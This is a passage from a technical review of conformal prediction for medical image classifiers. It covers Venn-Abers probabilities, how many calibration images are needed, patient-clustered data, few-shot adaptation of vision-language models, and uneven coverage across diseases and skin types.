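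Calibrating separately for three groups of scans, sorted by how much probable and possible calcium the network detected, improved the result. The best model then gave 56 of 81 test patients an interval that fell within a single category, and two of those categories were wrong. The other 25 patients, who would be referred to a doctor, included ten of the model's twelve errors. Average coverage across the models tested was 83%, slightly below the target. The calibration used 864 small sections of scans from only 72 patients, while the tests used whole scans, so the calibration and test data were not exchangeable. Weighted calibration, which other researchers have proposed for volume estimates, is meant to correct for such differences.

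### Two probabilities for one diagnosis

Doctors may also want an interval around the probability that a classifier reports, such as a 40% chance of melanoma. Venn-Abers prediction gives one for two-class problems by calibrating the classifier's output twice, once treating the new image as melanoma and once treating it as not melanoma. It uses isotonic regression, which sorts the calibration images by the network's score and fits the closest step function that never decreases. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a smaller share of melanomas than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives them their combined average.

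For a new lesion, the procedure is:

1. Add the lesion to the calibration images with the label "benign", fit the steps, and read off the value at the lesion's score. Call it p0.
2. Repeat with the label "melanoma". Call the value p1.
3. Report both probabilities.

Suppose ten calibration lesions, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is a melanoma. The new lesion's score falls between the seventh and the eighth. With the label 0, it joins a step of three lesions that contains one melanoma, so p0 is 1/3. With the label 1, the step contains two, so p1 is 2/3. The doctor sees a range from 33% to 67%, which is wide mostly because ten images are too few. If the step held 100 calibration lesions, 40 of them melanomas, and adding the new one left the step otherwise unchanged, the range would be 40/101 to 41/101, or 39.6% to 40.6%.

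The guarantee concerns calibration. Let P be whichever of the two probabilities belongs to the lesion's true label Y. Then

P(Y = 1 | P = p) = p.

For example, 40% of all lesions for which P is 40% are melanomas. This again follows from exchangeability and requires no assumption about the network. With the correct label attached, the new lesion is equally likely to be any of the lesions on its step, and the step's value is the share of melanomas among them.

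However, P depends on the true label, so the doctor does not know whether it is p0 or p1 for this patient. This hardly matters if the two are close together. They tend to be furthest apart where few calibration images have similar scores, and for a rare disease that includes the high scores that matter most. For example, if the new lesion joins a step of four lesions, three of them melanomas, the range is 60% to 80%.

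Unlike a prediction set, the range between the two Venn-Abers probabilities has no chosen error rate, so it is not a 90% interval. It is not guaranteed to contain the patient's own risk, and it does not measure how well the network separates melanomas from moles. A network that gave every lesion the same score would get a narrow range around the overall share of melanomas. That range would be well calibrated but of no use for an individual patient.

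*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, by van der Laan and Alaa, extends Venn-Abers calibration from two classes to numerical predictions and combines it with conformal intervals. The intervals have guaranteed coverage conditional on the calibrated prediction. For collarbone scans, that would mean 90% coverage among people with the same calibrated age estimate, such as 19, instead of only on average over all ages. Venema and colleagues' constant margin cannot guarantee coverage at each estimated age.

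None of the medical imaging studies described so far tested Venn-Abers prediction or this extension. It is therefore unclear how far apart the two probabilities would be for a rare disease with a few hundred calibration images, or whether doctors would find a pair of probabilities easier to use than a prediction set.

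## How many calibration images are needed

At a 90% target, the average guarantee holds whether there are nine calibration images or nine thousand. But Kladny and colleagues point out that this average applies to a hospital that labels a new calibration set before each round of use, which is rarely feasible. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps its threshold needs to know how far its own coverage may be from 90%.

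### The spread of actual coverage

Let the actual coverage be the share of all future patients whose prediction sets contain the truth when the hospital uses this one threshold. If the calibration images are independent draws from the same population as the future patients, actual coverage follows an exact formula. Angelopoulos and Bates credit it to Vovk, and it takes three steps to derive:

1. Replace each calibration score with the share of the whole population that scores at or below it. If no scores are equal, these n shares are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
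2. The threshold is the calibration score at rank r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉. The actual coverage is the share of the population at or below the threshold, so it equals the r-th smallest of the n random numbers.
3. The r-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters r and n + 1 − r.

With l as the integer part of (n + 1) · alpha, this gives

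actual coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l).

The formula does not depend on the network, the disease or the choice of score. If some scores are equal, the distribution becomes a lower bound, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains.

With 10 images and an error rate of 0.10, l is 1 and the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Actual coverage is below 85% only if all ten images happen to come from the 85% of cases with the lowest scores. The probability of that is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. The same formula gives these figures for larger calibration sets:

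| Calibration images | Rank of the threshold | Actual coverage in nine of ten calibrations | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74% to 99% | 20% |
| 50 | 46 | 83% to 96% | 11% |
| 200 | 181 | 86% to 93% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 88% to 92% | practically none |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration images for most purposes. Actual coverage varies from one calibration set to another. This spread shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. A hospital needs about 600 images to keep actual coverage within two percentage points of 90% in nine calibrations out of ten, and about 2,400 to keep it within one point.

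Calibrating on more images makes shortfalls in coverage smaller but more likely. The chance that actual coverage is below the 90% target is 35% with 10 images, 43% with 50 and 47% with 200. If many hospitals each calibrated on a large set, almost half would fall slightly short of the target.

Small calibration sets are riskier at strict targets. A 99% target needs at least 99 images. With exactly 99, the method misses 1% of cases on average, but about one hospital in seven would miss more than 2%.

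The limited number of test images adds a second source of random variation to published coverage figures. With a 90% target, 1,000 independent images for calibration and another 1,000 for testing, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for actual coverage. A study may therefore report 88% or 92% by chance, even if its method is correct.

### An experiment with colon tissue

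Kladny and colleagues checked how much coverage varies between calibration sets, using the collection of 100,000 bowel-tissue patches that also supplied the PathMNIST training images. They trained a network on 10,000 patches to recognise nine tissue types and split the rest into two parts. They drew many small calibration sets from one part and measured the coverage each gave on the other. With 10 images per set and a 90% target, 19% of the sets gave less than 85% coverage, close to the 20% from the formula. With 200 images per set, no set in their results fell below 85%.

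Average coverage was above 90% at every size, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem. The experiment isolates the effect of calibration set size because the calibration and test patches come from the same collection. Kladny and colleagues do not mention keeping each patient's patches together, and coverage would probably vary more if a hospital applied the threshold to new patients.

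### A guarantee for one calibration set

A hospital can ask for a stronger guarantee, that its own threshold gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. If 100 hospitals each calibrated once, about 95 of them would reach 90% coverage or more. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that split conformal prediction can provide this guarantee if the threshold is strict enough.

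The argument again counts images. Suppose the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores. Actual coverage is below 90% exactly when no more than n − k calibration images come from the tenth of the population with the highest scores. The number of such images follows a binomial distribution, so k has to be large enough that

Σ C(n, i) · 0.1^i · 0.9^(n − i) ≤ 0.05, summed over i = 0, …, n − k,

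where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n.

With 50 images, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-largest score instead of the fifth-largest, as in the ordinary method. The next table shows how much the higher rank widens intervals and enlarges sets. The interval widths assume that a network's measurement errors follow a normal distribution. The set sizes in the last column are based on *LATA*, in which Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tested nine medical classification tasks. APS sets there averaged 4.05 classes at a 90% target and 4.88 at 95%, and the sizes in the table are estimates along the straight line through those two points.

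| Calibration images | Ordinary rank | Rank for 95% confidence | Average coverage at that rank | Increase in interval width | Set size instead of 4.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 49 | 96.1% | 25% | 5.0 or more |
| 200 | 181 | 188 | 93.5% | 12% | about 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 91.5% | 5% | about 4.3 |

With 1,000 calibration images, requiring 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% makes the prediction sets only slightly larger. With 50, it adds about one diagnosis per patient. This guarantee requires at least 29 images to avoid listing every class, compared with 9 for a guarantee of 90% coverage on average. If the hospital sets a separate threshold for each disease, it needs these numbers of images for each disease.

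Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which lowers the error rate by √(−ln δ / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance of a shortfall, here 0.05. This formula is much more cautious than the binomial calculation, so it produces larger sets than necessary. With 200 images it requires a target of 98.7%, whereas the binomial calculation requires an average of 93.5%. With 50 images the simpler formula cannot be used. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also proposes changing the rank of the threshold, because the ordinary guarantee gives little information about a single small calibration set.

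Kladny and colleagues argue that guarantees of this kind become useful only with very large calibration sets. They consider the ordinary threshold, which with 200 images guarantees with confidence only that coverage is at least 86%, a weak guarantee for a 90% target. The stricter threshold restores the 90% guarantee but makes sets about 14% larger, which many clinics could accept. With ten images, no finite threshold can provide that guarantee, since even using the largest score as the threshold leaves a 35% chance of coverage below 90%.

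### Several images from one patient

These calculations count independent images, but images of one patient resemble one another, so the tenth adds less information than the first.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) analyzes the extreme case in which every patient contributes m identical scores. The threshold then depends only on the one distinct score from each patient, so coverage varies as much as it would with one image per patient. The lumbar spine study by Lu and colleagues had about 20 calibration patients with 15 gradings each. If each patient's scores had been identical, the standard deviation of coverage would have been about 6.3 percentage points. The measured standard deviation was 2.7 points, which is what about 120 independent gradings, or six per patient, would give.

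A weak resemblance between images is enough to cause such a loss. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates the effective number of images as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is a correlation between two images of the same patient. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) studies this problem for thresholds, where the relevant correlation is between the events that each image scores above the threshold. With 15 gradings per patient, a correlation of only 0.11 reduces 300 gradings to 120.

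Pooling all the images can also invalidate the average guarantee, because a patient with 200 tissue patches affects the threshold 200 times as much as a patient with one. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give each group of observations the same influence. Applied to images, their method has these steps:

1. Give each of the K calibration patients a weight of 1/(K + 1), and divide it equally among that patient's images.
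2. Assign the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) to an infinite score, which stands for the new patient.
3. Sort the scores and add up their weights. The threshold is the first score at which the total reaches 1 − alpha.

Coverage for one image from a new patient is then at least 1 − alpha. If no scores from different patients are equal, coverage exceeds the target by no more than 2/(K + 1). With nine patients and 100 patches from each, the finite scores have a total weight of exactly 0.9, so the threshold for a 90% target is the largest of the 900 scores. A finite threshold at this target therefore requires at least nine patients, however many images each one provides.

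The problem is most severe when a network makes a prediction for every point in a scan. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) concerns radiotherapy, where a network predicts the radiation dose in each voxel, a small cube of the patient's body. Pooling the errors of all voxels gives a very large calibration set but no valid guarantee. Setting a separate threshold for each voxel position is valid, but the same position can be inside one patient's head and outside another's body. The remaining option is to calculate one score per patient.

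A threshold that is valid for single images does not guarantee the same coverage for a whole patient. If a spine scan has 18 gradings and coverage is 90%, the scan will have 1.8 misses on average. To get all 18 prediction sets right at once, a developer can calibrate on each patient's largest score, but the sets will be larger. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026), which predicts survival from tissue slides, treats the patient as the unit throughout and keeps each patient's slides together when splitting the data.

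### Adapting a general model with 16 images per class

The shortage of labelled images is worst when a hospital needs the same few images for both training and calibration. This happens with vision-language models, which learn from pairs of images and text and can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a written description of each class. In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues tested three such models, for tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, on nine tasks with 4 to 19 classes. Average accuracy was 50% without training on the task and 67% after they fitted a simple classifier on top of each model with 16 labelled images per class.

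The obvious next step is to calibrate on the same 16 images per class, but this breaks the guarantee, just as calibrating on a network's training images does. Bozorgtabar and colleagues compare this shortcut with several alternatives, using LAC and a 90% target:

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, no adaptation | 50.2% | 89.0% | 3.99 |
| Adapting and calibrating on the same images | 67.1% | 84.2% | 2.40 |
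| Full conformal adaptation | 67.1% | 89.6% | 2.91 |
| SCA-T | 55.2% | 89.8% | 3.30 |
| LATA | 57.0% | 90.0% | 3.07 |

The shortcut gives the smallest sets, but they miss the true class in 16% of cases instead of 10%. The rows appear to combine studies that drew their calibration images in different ways, so the small differences between the last three methods are not a reliable basis for ranking them.

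Full conformal adaptation, the method of Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, applies full conformal prediction only to the small classifier. It refits that classifier for each new image and candidate class, so every labelled image can be used for both training and calibration without breaking the guarantee. Keeping the large network frozen makes this refitting practical. The method fits the classifier without a training loop, by representing each class as the vector of its text description plus the sum of the vectors of its labelled images. For a skin-tissue task with 16 classes, this took about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with at least 2.8 seconds for a classifier trained step by step. For all 30,000 test images, that is about 15 minutes compared with at least 23 hours.

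The sets were 27% smaller than with split conformal prediction without adaptation. Coverage still missed the target on some tasks, including prostate cancer grading, as it did with plain split conformal prediction. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues give three reasons: the test images come from new patients, the labelled sets contain equal numbers of each class while the test data do not, and the calibration sets are small. With 16 images in each of four classes, coverage would have a standard deviation of almost four percentage points even without the other two problems.

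Transductive methods instead adapt the model to the unlabelled images. In *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) pool the calibration and test images and adjust the classifier on all of them. Their method, SCA-T, favours confident predictions for each image while keeping the overall mix of predicted classes close to the mix in the calibration labels. It does not use the labels of individual calibration images, so it avoids the overfitting that makes the shortcut fail. In their own comparison, the average LAC set shrank from 4.00 to 3.30 classes and coverage rose slightly, from 89.4% to 89.8%. An existing transductive method, TransCLIP, gave sets of 2.16 classes but only 72.6% coverage, so pooling the images is not enough to maintain coverage.

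LATA also pools the images. It moves each image's class probabilities towards those of the 15 images most similar to it, which produced most of the reduction in set size. It takes about 0.05 seconds per image, compared with about one second for SCA-T. Both methods need a batch of test images, so they suit a screening programme better than a clinic that sees one patient at a time.

### Faster full conformal classifiers

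Refitting for every candidate class becomes slow when there are many classes. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) first uses a vision-language model to rule out unlikely classes. With a total error rate of 10%, a quick conformal step based on the text descriptions may discard the true class in up to 0.5% of cases. Full conformal prediction then examines the remaining classes at an error rate of 9.5%. The two error rates add up to 10%, so the combined procedure keeps its guarantee.

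The tests covered 11 collections of everyday, satellite and other non-medical images, with 16 labelled images per class and 50 random calibration sets for each collection. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the time per image fell from an estimated 500 seconds for step-by-step training to 0.33 seconds with a faster fitting rule, and to about 0.03 seconds once the first step had removed unlikely classes. At a 90% target, split conformal prediction, which used half of the labelled images to adapt the model and half to calibrate it, reached at least 89.5% coverage in 77.1% of runs. The new method did so in 81.8%, partly because adding the two error rates makes it slightly cautious. The gap was larger at a 95% target, where split conformal prediction reached at least 94.5% coverage in 79.5% of runs and the new method did so in 88.7%.

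The median set shrank from 2.1 to 1.9 classes, but the mean rose from 2.2 to 2.3 because difficult images got larger sets. A typical medical task has too few classes to need the first step. For tasks with tens or a few hundred classes, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu recommend ordinary full conformal prediction with their fast fitting rule. That rule is an approximation, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply, but they found only negligible differences from exact versions.

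In *Modeling and Understanding Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to networks trained in the usual way. They estimate the effect of adding or removing one image with a single correction to the network's weights. On 10,015 skin photographs with seven diagnoses, the average set had about 1.69 classes at a 90% coverage target, compared with 2.4 for an older approximation, and was about as small as with complete retraining. Processing 40 photographs took about 26 minutes, compared with more than 150 minutes for the older method. They did not compare their sets with those of split conformal prediction, so the experiment does not show whether a hospital would gain anything from the extra computation.

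Full conformal methods also lack the simple guarantee for a single calibration set. In 2022, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* noted that a finite-sample result of this kind was known only for split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) reports that such a result requires algorithmic stability, meaning that adding or removing one image barely changes the fitted model. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its own coverage can calculate the threshold for split conformal prediction from n alone, but for a full conformal method it would also have to show that its classifier is stable.

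## Coverage by disease and by patient group

A large calibration set brings a hospital's overall coverage close to the target, but it does not even out coverage between diseases or groups of patients. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) of the German Cancer Research Center give the example of a skin classifier with a 90% target, used on patients of whom 95% are white and 5% are Black. The sets could contain the true diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the Black patients, and overall coverage would still meet the target:

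0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%

Among 1,000 patients, the prediction sets would miss the diagnosis for 76 of the 950 white patients and 19 of the 50 Black patients, so Black patients would be 5% of the group but have 20% of the misses. The guarantee allows a larger gap, because overall coverage would still reach 90% if coverage were 94.8% among white patients and every set for a Black patient missed the diagnosis.

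### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each patient

Ideally, each patient's set would have a 90% chance of containing the correct diagnosis, given that patient's own image. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of images and diseases only if its sets contain, on average, at least (1 − alpha) · K of the K classes for any given image. With eight skin diagnoses and a 90% target, that minimum is 7.2 classes, the same as for a network that outputs pure noise.

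The proof compares two imaginary populations:

1. Pick one image, say a photograph of a perfectly typical mole. The chance that exactly this image, pixel for pixel, is also in the calibration set is zero.
2. Imagine a second population that differs from the real one only at this image. There, a lesion that looks exactly like this is equally likely to be any of the eight diagnoses.
3. The promise has to hold in the second population too. A set with m of the eight classes contains a randomly chosen diagnosis with probability m/8, so the average m must be at least 7.2.
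4. Calibration data from the two populations look the same, so the method returns the same sets for this image in both. The average set for the typical mole therefore has at least 7.2 classes in the real population as well.

For a measurement, the same argument implies that the average interval is infinitely wide. The argument depends on requiring the guarantee to hold even for unrealistic populations, in which one image has a different diagnosis or measurement from all its near-copies. Methods that assume similar images have similar diagnoses can approach 90% coverage for each patient as the data grow, but they don't guarantee it for a finite number of images.

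A weaker guarantee would be 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, however the group is defined. Raising the overall target to 99.5% is one way to achieve this, because even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would amount to 0.5% of all patients, or at most a tenth of the group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must cover every possible group. But useful guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups, such as the diseases on the list or a few skin types.

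### Moles and the six other diagnoses

Mehrtens and colleagues measured how uneven coverage is in practice. They trained five ResNet-34 networks on each of two datasets. HAM10000 contains photographs of seven skin conditions, and the networks classified 77.8% of them correctly. CAMELYON17 contains tissue slides from five clinics. The researchers cut these into small patches with or without tumour, and the networks classified 97.6% of the patches correctly. For each network, the team drew ten random calibration sets, with 500 images for HAM10000 and 1,000 for CAMELYON17, built prediction sets with APS and averaged the results.

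Overall coverage met the target on both collections. On HAM10000, however, coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma. A clinic would want the opposite, because missing a melanoma is far worse than missing a mole.

The imbalance arises because about two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show moles. Most calibration scores come from moles, which the networks recognise easily, so the single threshold suits moles better than other lesions. If the sets contained the correct diagnosis for 97% of the moles, 76% coverage of the other lesions would be enough to reach 90% overall. In the lumbar spine study, coverage was similarly highest at the disc levels where nearly every patient is healthy.

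Uneven coverage also makes overall coverage depend on the mix of patients. With the same 97% coverage for moles and 76% for other lesions, a clinic where only 40% of lesions are moles would get about 84% overall. Mehrtens and colleagues found this on CAMELYON17, where coverage missed the target after they changed the proportions of tumour and normal patches in the test data. Coverage also missed the target on slides from two clinics not used in training, until the team recalibrated on 1,000 images from those clinics.

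### A separate threshold for each disease or group

The usual remedy is Mondrian calibration, which divides the calibration images into groups and computes a threshold for each group from that group's scores alone. The rank argument then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 1 − alpha in each.

If the groups are known before the diagnosis, as with sex or skin type, a new patient simply gets the threshold of their own group. If the groups are the diseases themselves, the true group is unknown, so the method compares each candidate diagnosis with its own threshold:

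C(X) = {y : s(X, y) ≤ q_y}

Here q_y is the threshold from the calibration images whose true class is y. Vovk described this version for split conformal prediction in 2012. It guarantees, for example, that the set contains melanoma for at least 90% of melanoma patients, which is a guarantee of sensitivity. A hospital can also choose a different error rate for each disease, such as 5% for melanoma and 15% for moles.

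The coverage guarantee for melanoma does not limit how many harmless lesions also get melanoma in their prediction sets. Suppose, with invented numbers and the LAC score (one minus the softmax value), that the shared threshold is 0.80, while separate calibration gives 0.95 for melanoma and 0.40 for moles. A photograph with softmax values of 0.88 for mole and 0.07 for melanoma scores 0.12 and 0.93. Its set is "mole" with the shared threshold and "mole or melanoma" with separate thresholds. The separate thresholds put melanoma in the set of every patient whose melanoma softmax value is at least 0.05.

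Separate thresholds also need many more calibration images. The skin collection that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used has 239 dermatofibromas among 23,254 images, so a random calibration set of 500 would contain about five. A 90% coverage target needs at least nine, so the threshold for dermatofibroma would be infinite and the diagnosis would appear in every patient's set. Their own calibration set of 1,488 images would contain about 15, enough for a finite threshold, but a single unusual photograph could still determine its value.

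The number of calibration images needed multiplies when groups combine several attributes. Eight diseases, six skin types and two sexes make 96 groups, which need at least 864 calibration images for a 90% target, or 19,200 for a fairly stable 200 per group. These totals assume that the images are spread evenly across groups, but rare diseases in small patient groups have fewer. Mehrtens and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle to using the method for rare conditions. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), on predictions for patients with Alzheimer's disease, likewise warns that thresholds for subgroups with only a few calibration cases are unreliable.

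Coarser groups need fewer images, but coverage can vary within them. A single threshold for all women can give 90% coverage on average while younger women get 95% and older women 80%. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a correction that keeps the guarantee for each coarse group and reduces differences in coverage within it, without retraining the network. They also derive a limit on how much of these differences any method can remove.

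### Equal coverage across skin types

Lu and colleagues brought the idea of equalized coverage to dermatology. Yaniv Romano and colleagues had proposed it in 2020 for predicting measurements. It requires the same coverage in every protected group, which Mondrian calibration can provide. Lu's team used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from lightest to darkest, and the collection of photographs of 114 skin conditions mentioned earlier. They trained an 18-layer network five times and compared ordinary APS with a version that has a separate threshold for each skin type. For both versions, they computed the average difference in coverage and in set size between pairs of skin types:

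| Coverage target | Coverage difference, one threshold | Coverage difference, separate thresholds | Size difference, one threshold | Size difference, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 points | 2.5 points | 3.7 classes | 10.0 classes |
| 80% | 3.1 points | 2.8 points | 3.1 classes | 7.4 classes |
| 70% | 4.8 points | 3.1 points | 8.2 classes | 43.8 classes |
| 50% | 6.7 points | 5.6 points | 2.6 classes | 9.9 classes |

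At a 90% target, separate thresholds did not make coverage more equal, and they nearly tripled the differences in set size. They made coverage more equal only at lower targets, which few clinics would choose.

At 90% coverage, there was probably little inequality between skin types to remove. If each skin type had 300 calibration and 300 test images, chance alone would produce an average coverage difference of almost three percentage points, even with a fair method. The darkest skin type makes up about 4% of the collection, or roughly 660 photographs for training, calibration and testing combined.

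With a separate threshold for each skin type, the median prediction set grew for the lightest and darkest skin. Lu and colleagues consider the larger sets useful because they show where the classifier is less certain. They suggest that lesions on the lightest skin are harder to classify because more of them are malignant, and that lesions on the darkest skin are harder because the training data included few examples.

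In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) repeated the comparison on the same collection with a 90% target. Ordinary calibration gave sets of 27.3 conditions on average, and the skin type with the lowest coverage had 86%. Separate thresholds raised the average to 27.5 conditions and left the lowest coverage at 86%.

In the same experiment, coverage differed from the target by an average of 1.9 percentage points across skin types and 7.7 points across diseases. Some of the larger difference across diseases arises because many of the 114 diseases have few test images, but the comparison suggests that coverage depends more on a patient's disease than on their skin type.

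Equal coverage may also be the wrong goal. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) describes randomized trials in which people used prediction sets to make decisions, and equalizing coverage led to unequal outcomes between groups. A plausible reason is that larger sets are less helpful to the groups that receive them. The researchers proposed equalizing set size instead. For a medical classifier, however, equal set sizes could hide a weakness, since a set of three diagnoses would miss the correct one more often for the group on which the classifier is least accurate. To check for this, a hospital has to look at both coverage and set size for each group. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that several methods designed for fairness raised coverage in sensitive groups on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, but often with much larger sets.

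### A foundation model on two skin collections

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used set size as a measure of fairness. They trained a small classifier on the output of a frozen foundation model, a large network that Google had pre-trained on many skin images. They tested it with an 80% coverage target on two collections, one with eight diagnoses and mostly white patients, and the other, from the Asan Medical Centre, with 12 diagnoses and Asian patients. Accuracy was similar, at 70.3% and 68.8% respectively.

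In the first collection, most sets had one or two diagnoses, including for patients aged 30 to 60, who made up most of the sample, and for lesions on the torso. In the Asian collection, most sets had several. The Asian collection has four more possible diagnoses, and its images are ordinary clinical photographs, while those in the first are close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Either difference could lengthen the sets, so their length does not show that the model works worse for Asian patients.

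The study does not report coverage by sex, age or body site. For each disease and age band, it gives the share of patients whose true diagnosis is among the two most probable labels in their set. This share was 80% to 100% in the first collection and about 70% to 90% in the Asian collection. Coverage is at least this high, because those two labels are part of the set. In the first collection, coverage must therefore have reached the 80% target for every disease and age band and exceeded it for some.

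Yet the study also reports that overall coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of its targets. Both results can be true only if nearly all the shares were close to 80%, so one of them was probably calculated differently. The safest conclusion is that sets were mostly small in the first collection, but that equal coverage across its patients remains unproven.

### Shared thresholds for similar classes

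Several methods aim for more even coverage without a full calibration set for each disease. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) proposes grouping classes whose calibration scores have similar distributions and giving each cluster one threshold. Calibration images of a more common disease can then help set the threshold for a rare tumour that is about as hard for the network to classify. Coverage for a single class depends on how closely the score distributions in its cluster match, and a class with very few images is hard to assign to a cluster.

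Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, avoid splitting the calibration set altogether. They call the commonest classes, which together make up a chosen share of all images such as 70%, the head, and the rest the tail. Their score adds a RAPS-like penalty, but only to head classes:

s_new = s + lambda · max(0, r − k), if y is a head class

Here r is the rank of class y, and k is the number of ranks without a penalty. The penalty keeps common classes out of a set when the network ranks them low, so the threshold must admit more rare classes to keep overall coverage at 90%. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the penalty reduced the difference in coverage between common and rare classes from 2.18 to 1.11 percentage points, and the average APS set shrank from 36.4 to 34.0 classes. A second version of the penalty, scaled by how common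 each class is, reduced the average coverage gap across individual classes from 19.0 to 15.9 points with sets of similar size. Neither version guarantees coverage for any particular class, and a gap of 15.9 points is still large.

The method helps rare classes, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses 30,835 skin lesions with a specific diagnosis, of which 50% are moles, 19% melanomas and 14% basal cell carcinomas. With a 70% cut-off, all three would be head classes, and the penalty would make it harder for a low-ranked melanoma to enter a set. A clinic would do better to define the groups by how serious the disease is.

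### Groups by difficulty

Thresholds can also depend on how hard an image is to classify, without using the patient's personal details or the true diagnosis. In *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, Jang and Lee (2026) add slight random noise to each image several times and measure how much the network's output changes. They sort the images by this measure, divide them into equal-sized groups and calibrate each group separately. The coverage guarantee for each group requires separate sets of images for defining the groups and for calibrating them.

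Researchers tested nine networks on ImageNet with a 90% coverage target and measured coverage in 50 bands of difficulty. With a single LAC threshold, coverage in the worst band differed from the target by 30 percentage points on average. The new method, which uses a separate threshold for each difficulty group, reduced this gap to 5 points. The gap for APS was 6.5 points, and its sets were the largest of all the methods. The new method's sets were larger than those of ordinary LAC but similar in size to those of the other methods. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers defined the 50 bands with the same noise test that the method uses.

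Jang and Lee also used photographs of the retina to predict how well patients could see, with coverage targets of 60% to 80%. The widths of their intervals matched the network's actual errors more closely than those of the other methods did. But the groups were small, so the intervals covered more patients than intended and were wider than necessary.

A network can be stable but wrong, and its mistake is then placed in an "easy" group. Kaur and colleagues use a trust score meant to catch such cases. The score is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class. A low score means that the image looks more like some other class, even if the network is confident. Their method lets the threshold vary smoothly with the network's confidence and the trust score.

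On the skin photographs, the method raised the lowest coverage for any skin type from 86% to 87% without using the skin-type labels, while the average set grew from 27.3 to 30.2 conditions. On ImageNet, the average coverage gap across bands of confidence and trust fell from 6.4 to 4.4 percentage points, but the average set grew much more, from 4.3 to 22.4 classes. On a dataset of place photographs with many rare classes, the sets became smaller, so the effect on set size depends heavily on the data.

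### More calibration images or a better classifier

If a hospital obtains another hundred labelled melanomas, it can use them for calibration or for training. Mehrtens and colleagues mention this debate and suggest that improving the classifier may be the better use. Setting a separate threshold for each disease raises coverage of an under-covered disease by adding it to more patients' prediction sets, whereas a better classifier can raise its coverage while making the sets smaller.

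Calibration images should be real even when some training images are AI-generated, because generated images are not exchangeable with photographs of new patients. Ghosh and colleagues classified photographs of the mouth as showing harmless lesions, lesions that may become cancer, or cancer. Because their collection has only 129 real oral cancers, they added 750 AI-generated images of oral cancer to the training data, but they calibrated and tested only on real photographs.

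The developers used an 80% target and one threshold for all three classes. A separate threshold for oral cancer would have guaranteed 80% coverage of cancers on average without extra training images, but it might have added cancer to the prediction sets of more patients with harmless lesions. Further training would not guarantee that coverage, and the developers would need test images to measure any improvement.

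Extra calibration images also quickly become less useful. With a 90% target, actual coverage lies between about 78% and 98% in nine of ten calibrations that use 20 images of a disease, and between about 86% and 93% with 200 images. If a hospital wants a guarantee for a disease, the first few dozen images of that disease are therefore most useful for calibration. Images beyond the first few hundred are probably more useful for training, if the hospital can retrain its classifier.

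## A new scanner, hospital or mix of patients

Separate thresholds for each disease or group make coverage more even, but only while new images resemble the calibration images. A hospital that replaces its scanner or buys a classifier calibrated elsewhere can lose the overall coverage guarantee as well.

### The step of the proof that fails

In the rank argument, the new patient's score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) isolates this step. If the data are exchangeable and we know all n + 1 scores but not which one belongs to the new patient, each score has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the new one. The proof needs exchangeability only for this step.

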